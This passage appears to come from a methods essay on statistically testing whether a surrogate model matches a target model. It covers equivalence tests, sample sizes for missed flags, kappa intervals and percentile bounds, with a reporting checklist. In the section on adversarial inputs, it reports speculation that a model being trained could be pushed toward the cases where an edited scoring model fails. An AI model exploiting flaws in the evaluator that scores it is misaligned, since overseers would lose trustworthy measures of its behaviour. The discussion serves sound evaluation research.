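An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the surrogate passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. For paired outputs, let $\bar d$ be the average difference, $s$ the standard deviation of the differences, $n$ the number of inputs and $\delta$ the margin. Then

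$$t_L = \frac{\bar d+\delta}{s/\sqrt n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_U = \frac{\bar d-\delta}{s/\sqrt n}$$

The surrogate passes at the 5% level if $t_L$ is above a critical value (about 1.65 for large samples) and $t_U$ is below minus that value. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the average difference must lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

In the invented example of ten payments, the surrogate's log-odds were 0.8 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.51. Suppose the bank had set a margin of 1. Then $t_L$ is 11.3 and $t_U$ is −1.25. With ten inputs, $t_U$ would have to be below −1.83 to pass, so the surrogate fails even though its average difference is inside the margin. With 40 payments and the same average and spread, $t_U$ would be −2.5 and the surrogate would pass.

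It would pass even though about a third of its individual scores were more than 1 away from the target's. This equivalence test checks only the average difference, so passing it shows only an aggregate match. *To tolerate or to agree*, a tutorial on comparing clinical methods, counts two methods as interchangeable only if their individual differences are too small to matter. For a surrogate, the limits of agreement would have to fall inside the margin, with allowance for their uncertainty. The tutorial also warns that the usual limits are too narrow in small samples. For the ten payments, they were −0.2 and 1.8, while a 95% prediction interval for the next payment, which allows for the sample size, runs from −0.4 to 2.0.

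For labels, a one-sided version is enough, because the only concern is that the surrogate misses too many flags. The upper confidence limit for its miss rate has to be below the margin.

### Would a useless surrogate pass?

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) applied equivalence tests to GPT-4's predictions of the results of survey experiments. The tests covered 156 comparisons and used a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, taken from a common benchmark for small effects. GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons. Predicting "no effect" every time would have passed on 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 passed.

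GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the observed effects. GPT-4 also passed on 16 comparisons where a prediction of "no effect" failed, when noise alone would have produced about 1.6. Those 16 are much better evidence than the total of 58. In a later test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched people's changes in intention on three targets, but "no effect" would have passed on all three. Its beliefs about other people's views shifted by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for the human participants.

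The same check works for surrogates and takes no extra queries. In the rare-flag example, a surrogate that never flags anything would pass any test that allows more than 1% overall disagreement. Like a comparison with an unrelated teacher's student, this check shows how much of a surrogate's agreement could be reached without imitating the model.

Shao and colleagues also note that noise in the original data limits how small a margin a study can test. If the simulated and human results are independent, no number of simulated participants can make up for too few human ones. Testing a margin of 0.20 standard deviations requires about 136 people in each of two groups, and a margin of 0.10 requires about 540. A surrogate study can often avoid some of this noise by giving the surrogate and the original model the same inputs, because the variation they share cancels when one result is subtracted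 from the other.

### Counting misses

The bank wants to rule out a miss rate of 5% or more. If the surrogate missed exactly 5% of the target's flags, the chance of seeing no misses among $n$ randomly chosen flagged inputs would be $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. If the bank tests 59 such inputs and finds no misses, it can therefore rule out a miss rate that high at 95% confidence.

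Researchers who study drug side effects use the rule of three for such cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if an event never occurs among $n$ patients, the upper 95% limit for its probability is about $3/n$. To rule out a miss rate of 1%, the bank would need about 300 flagged inputs without a miss.

If the target flags 1% of inputs, finding 59 flagged inputs takes about 5,900 random inputs on average, and about 7,200 to be 95% sure of finding all 59. A bank with logs of the target's flags can use stratified sampling instead, drawing directly from the flagged payments and running the surrogate on only 59 of them.

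A surrogate can be good enough and still fail this test. If it really misses 2% of flags, it will get through 59 inputs without a miss only 30% of the time. Allowing a few misses in a larger sample gives it a better chance, with the same protection against a miss rate of 5%:

| Flagged inputs tested | Misses allowed | Random inputs needed | Chance of passing if it misses 1% | Chance of passing if it misses 2% |
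|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5,900 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 9,300 | 76% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 12,400 | 87% | 55% |

The bank has to pick a row before it starts testing. If it tests 59 inputs, finds one miss and then continues to 93, a surrogate that misses 5% of flags has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of less than 5%.

To have 95% confidence in 20 slices jointly, the bank needs 117 flagged inputs without a miss in each slice, only about twice as many as it would need if it checked a single slice. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a similar ratio for a different guarantee, that the choice of a circuit's components is stable. Covering all 3,840 candidate components of a network took only about twice as many samples as covering one.

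For numerical outputs, the sample has to be large enough to locate the limits of agreement. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives a formula that Bland recommends:

$$n = 3\left(\frac{2\times1.96\,s}{w}\right)^2$$

Here $w$ is the full width of the 95% confidence interval around each limit. With the payments' standard deviation of 0.51, estimating each limit to within 0.1 in log-odds takes about 300 inputs. Halving the width requires four times as many inputs.

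### More inputs or more repeats?

If the target's answers vary from run to run, researchers must also decide how often to repeat each input. Adding a new input usually improves an estimate of an average more than repeating an old one. Repeats matter when a claim is about the target's usual answer to an input, or about whether it ever gives a certain answer.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses from a Llama model to each prompt, using different random seeds and settings. A single response had the same label as the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts. With three responses, the figure rose to 95%, and the paper recommends at least three.

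Finding rare answers takes many more runs per prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gave a Qwen model 5,694 prompts and counted unsafe responses. The overall rate was 7.50% with five runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Five runs were enough to estimate the overall rate, but far too few to find the prompts that could cause a failure. Even if all five responses to a prompt are safe, its true failure rate could be as high as 45%.

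### Intervals for kappa

Kappa and error consistency have no equally simple rule, but Klein and colleagues show how to bootstrap an interval. Each bootstrap sample consists of $n$ inputs drawn at random with replacement from the $n$ test inputs, with each input's two outputs kept together. The middle 95% of the scores from thousands of these samples form the interval.

In their simulations, with a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 inputs. The gap between people and networks in the 2021 comparison they reanalysed was roughly the same size, and each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten networks on this measure could have been second best.

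When accuracy is close to perfect, the estimates are also biased downwards, because error consistency drops to 0 whenever one model makes no errors in a sample. If a model makes one error on 100 inputs, 37% of the bootstrap samples leave that error out. If it makes ten errors on 1,000 inputs, almost no samples leave out all ten.

Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 inputs per model, with the model's accuracy on them around 75% and no higher than 90%. A bank whose model is right 99% of the time could meet the accuracy recommendation only by choosing unusually hard payments.

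Kappa can be imprecise even on a large test set. In the rare-flag example, kappa was 0.39 on 10,000 inputs, but the 95% interval is roughly 0.31 to 0.48 because only 160 of those inputs had a flag from either model.

### A bound for nearly all inputs

For circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived a bound on percentiles. If a researcher wants a value that at least 95% of a circuit's divergences stay below, the 95th percentile of a sample could easily be too low by chance. The researcher therefore uses a slightly higher percentile of the sample, raised by a margin $\epsilon$.

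Take $n$ independent inputs, sort their divergences from smallest to largest, and use the one in position $k = (p+\epsilon)n$, rounded up. This is at least as high as the true percentile $p$ with probability

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$$

The formula works because each divergence has probability $p$ of falling below the true percentile. The bound is too low only if $k$ or more of them do.

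For $p = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 95% confidence requires 1,282 inputs. Then $k$ is 0.96 × 1,282, rounded up to 1,231. On average, about 1,218 of the divergences fall below the true 95th percentile, with a standard deviation of 7.8. The bound fails only if at least 1,231 fall below it, which happens about 5% of the time. The researcher can therefore report the 1,231st smallest divergence, which is the 52nd largest, as the bound.

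With $\epsilon = 0.04$, 59 inputs are enough, the same number as for the missed flags, and the bound is the largest divergence among them. The drawback is that the largest of 59 values may be far above the true 95th percentile, which would make a good circuit look bad.

The inputs must be independent. The million pairs in the main test of the three circuits weren't, because they reused the same 1,000 inputs, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 samples. This lowers the confidence for the 95th percentile to about 92%.

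### Inputs chosen by an adversary

These guarantees apply only to inputs drawn the same way as the test set. They limit how often a surrogate fails, but not how severe the worst failure can be. A fraudster who knows that the target lets through every payment with a certain reference code will use that code every time. If the code appears in one ordinary payment in 10,000, a random sample of 5,900 payments will miss it more than half the time. Even a sample of 30,000 has only a 95% chance of including it.

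One example may not be enough to recognise the rule, and some inputs can never appear in a sample. The indirect-object sentences, for example, use only eight objects, so no sample of them could show how the circuit handles any other object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worry about systems that search for weaknesses. They speculate that if researchers used a circuit to edit a model that scores another model's behaviour, training might lead the scored model to exactly those cases where the edit fails.

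A deliberate search for bad inputs can prove that a surrogate fails. If the search finds nothing, that is evidence only against weaknesses that this kind of search would have found.

### What clinical guidelines recommend

Eight specialists published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) in 2011, because reports of such studies often left out what readers needed to interpret them. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) lists 15 items for researchers to report, including how they chose the sample size and the subjects, how many repeat measurements they took and whether these were independent, how uncertain their estimates are, and what the results mean in practice.

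In *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) explain why researchers should consider these items before collecting data. A student asked for statistical help after comparing two ways of examining artery walls at 2,625 points. All the points came from five vessels in three patients, so they were far from independent, and the ordinary limits of agreement didn't apply. As far as the advisers know, nobody reported the agreement analysis. If a study tests a surrogate on 2,625 prompts written from three templates, the prompts are also far from independent.

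An update of GRRAS is under way. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still confuse agreement with reliability, which is the ability to tell subjects apart. The review that will inform the update excludes methods meant only for automated systems, so people who study surrogates will probably have to adapt the new guidelines themselves.

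When no true standard is available for a yes-or-no test, the FDA advises researchers to publish the full table of results, describe the older test, and report positive and negative agreement as both fractions and percentages, with confidence intervals. They should also say which test is the reference, since swapping the two changes the figures.

The agency discourages using overall agreement or kappa alone. In one of its hypothetical examples, two new tests each agree with an older one on 552 of 572 people, or 96.5%. One new test detects 40 of the 59 people who are positive on the older test, and the other detects 40 of 41.

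Some tests also return unclear results, as language models do when they refuse to answer or reply in the wrong format. Dropping these cases can bias the figures. The FDA suggests, as one option, calculating agreement twice, counting all unclear results first as positive and then as negative.

### A reporting list for surrogate studies

A surrogate study could cover the same ground with seven items:

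1. The claim, the decision that depends on it, and the margin, with a statement that the researchers fixed the margin before they saw the results.
2. The exact versions and settings of both models. For a circuit, this includes how the researchers disabled the rest of the network.
3. How they chose the inputs, how many are independent, and whether they used any of them to build the surrogate.
4. The full table of paired answers for each slice, including unusable ones. For numerical outputs, the bias and the limits of agreement.
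5. A 95% interval for every figure that the claim depends on.
6. How often the target agrees with itself.
7. The scores of a trivial surrogate and of an unrelated model of similar accuracy.

The researchers should also publish both models' outputs for each input. Klein and colleagues had to estimate their Brain-Score intervals from assumptions because nobody had stored the networks' outputs for individual images. If the inputs are confidential, others can still calculate most of the measures from the paired outputs and the name of each slice.

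Most of this takes only some writing and a few minutes of computing. The sixth item requires extra runs of the target, but a random subset of a few hundred inputs is usually enough. The unrelated model has to run on every test input, though this requires no new queries to the target.

### When the target allows only a few queries

Suppose a researcher can send a closed model only 60 inputs. If there is already a log of inputs the model flagged, the researcher can run the surrogate on the log to test for missed flags without using any of the 60.

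Without a log, 60 random inputs are a poor choice for testing a rare flag. If the target flags 1% of inputs, a surrogate that never flags anything has about a 55% chance of agreeing with it on all 60. The researcher could instead send the target 60 inputs that the surrogate flags, and estimate the proportion that the target flags too. This supports a narrow claim about the surrogate's false alarms but doesn't measure how many flags it misses.

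With so few queries, the first, third and fourth items on the list matter most. They require no extra queries, and without them readers can't tell what the 60 answers are evidence for. The confidence interval will be wide whatever the researcher does. In the FDA's example, 40 of 44 positives matched, and the 95% interval for positive agreement runs from 79% to 96%.

Repeating some of the queries would add little. Even if the target gave the same answer twice on all ten repeated inputs, it could still change its answer on up to 26% of inputs. If the interface returns probabilities, the researcher should record those instead, because a single query then shows roughly how often the target would repeat its answer.
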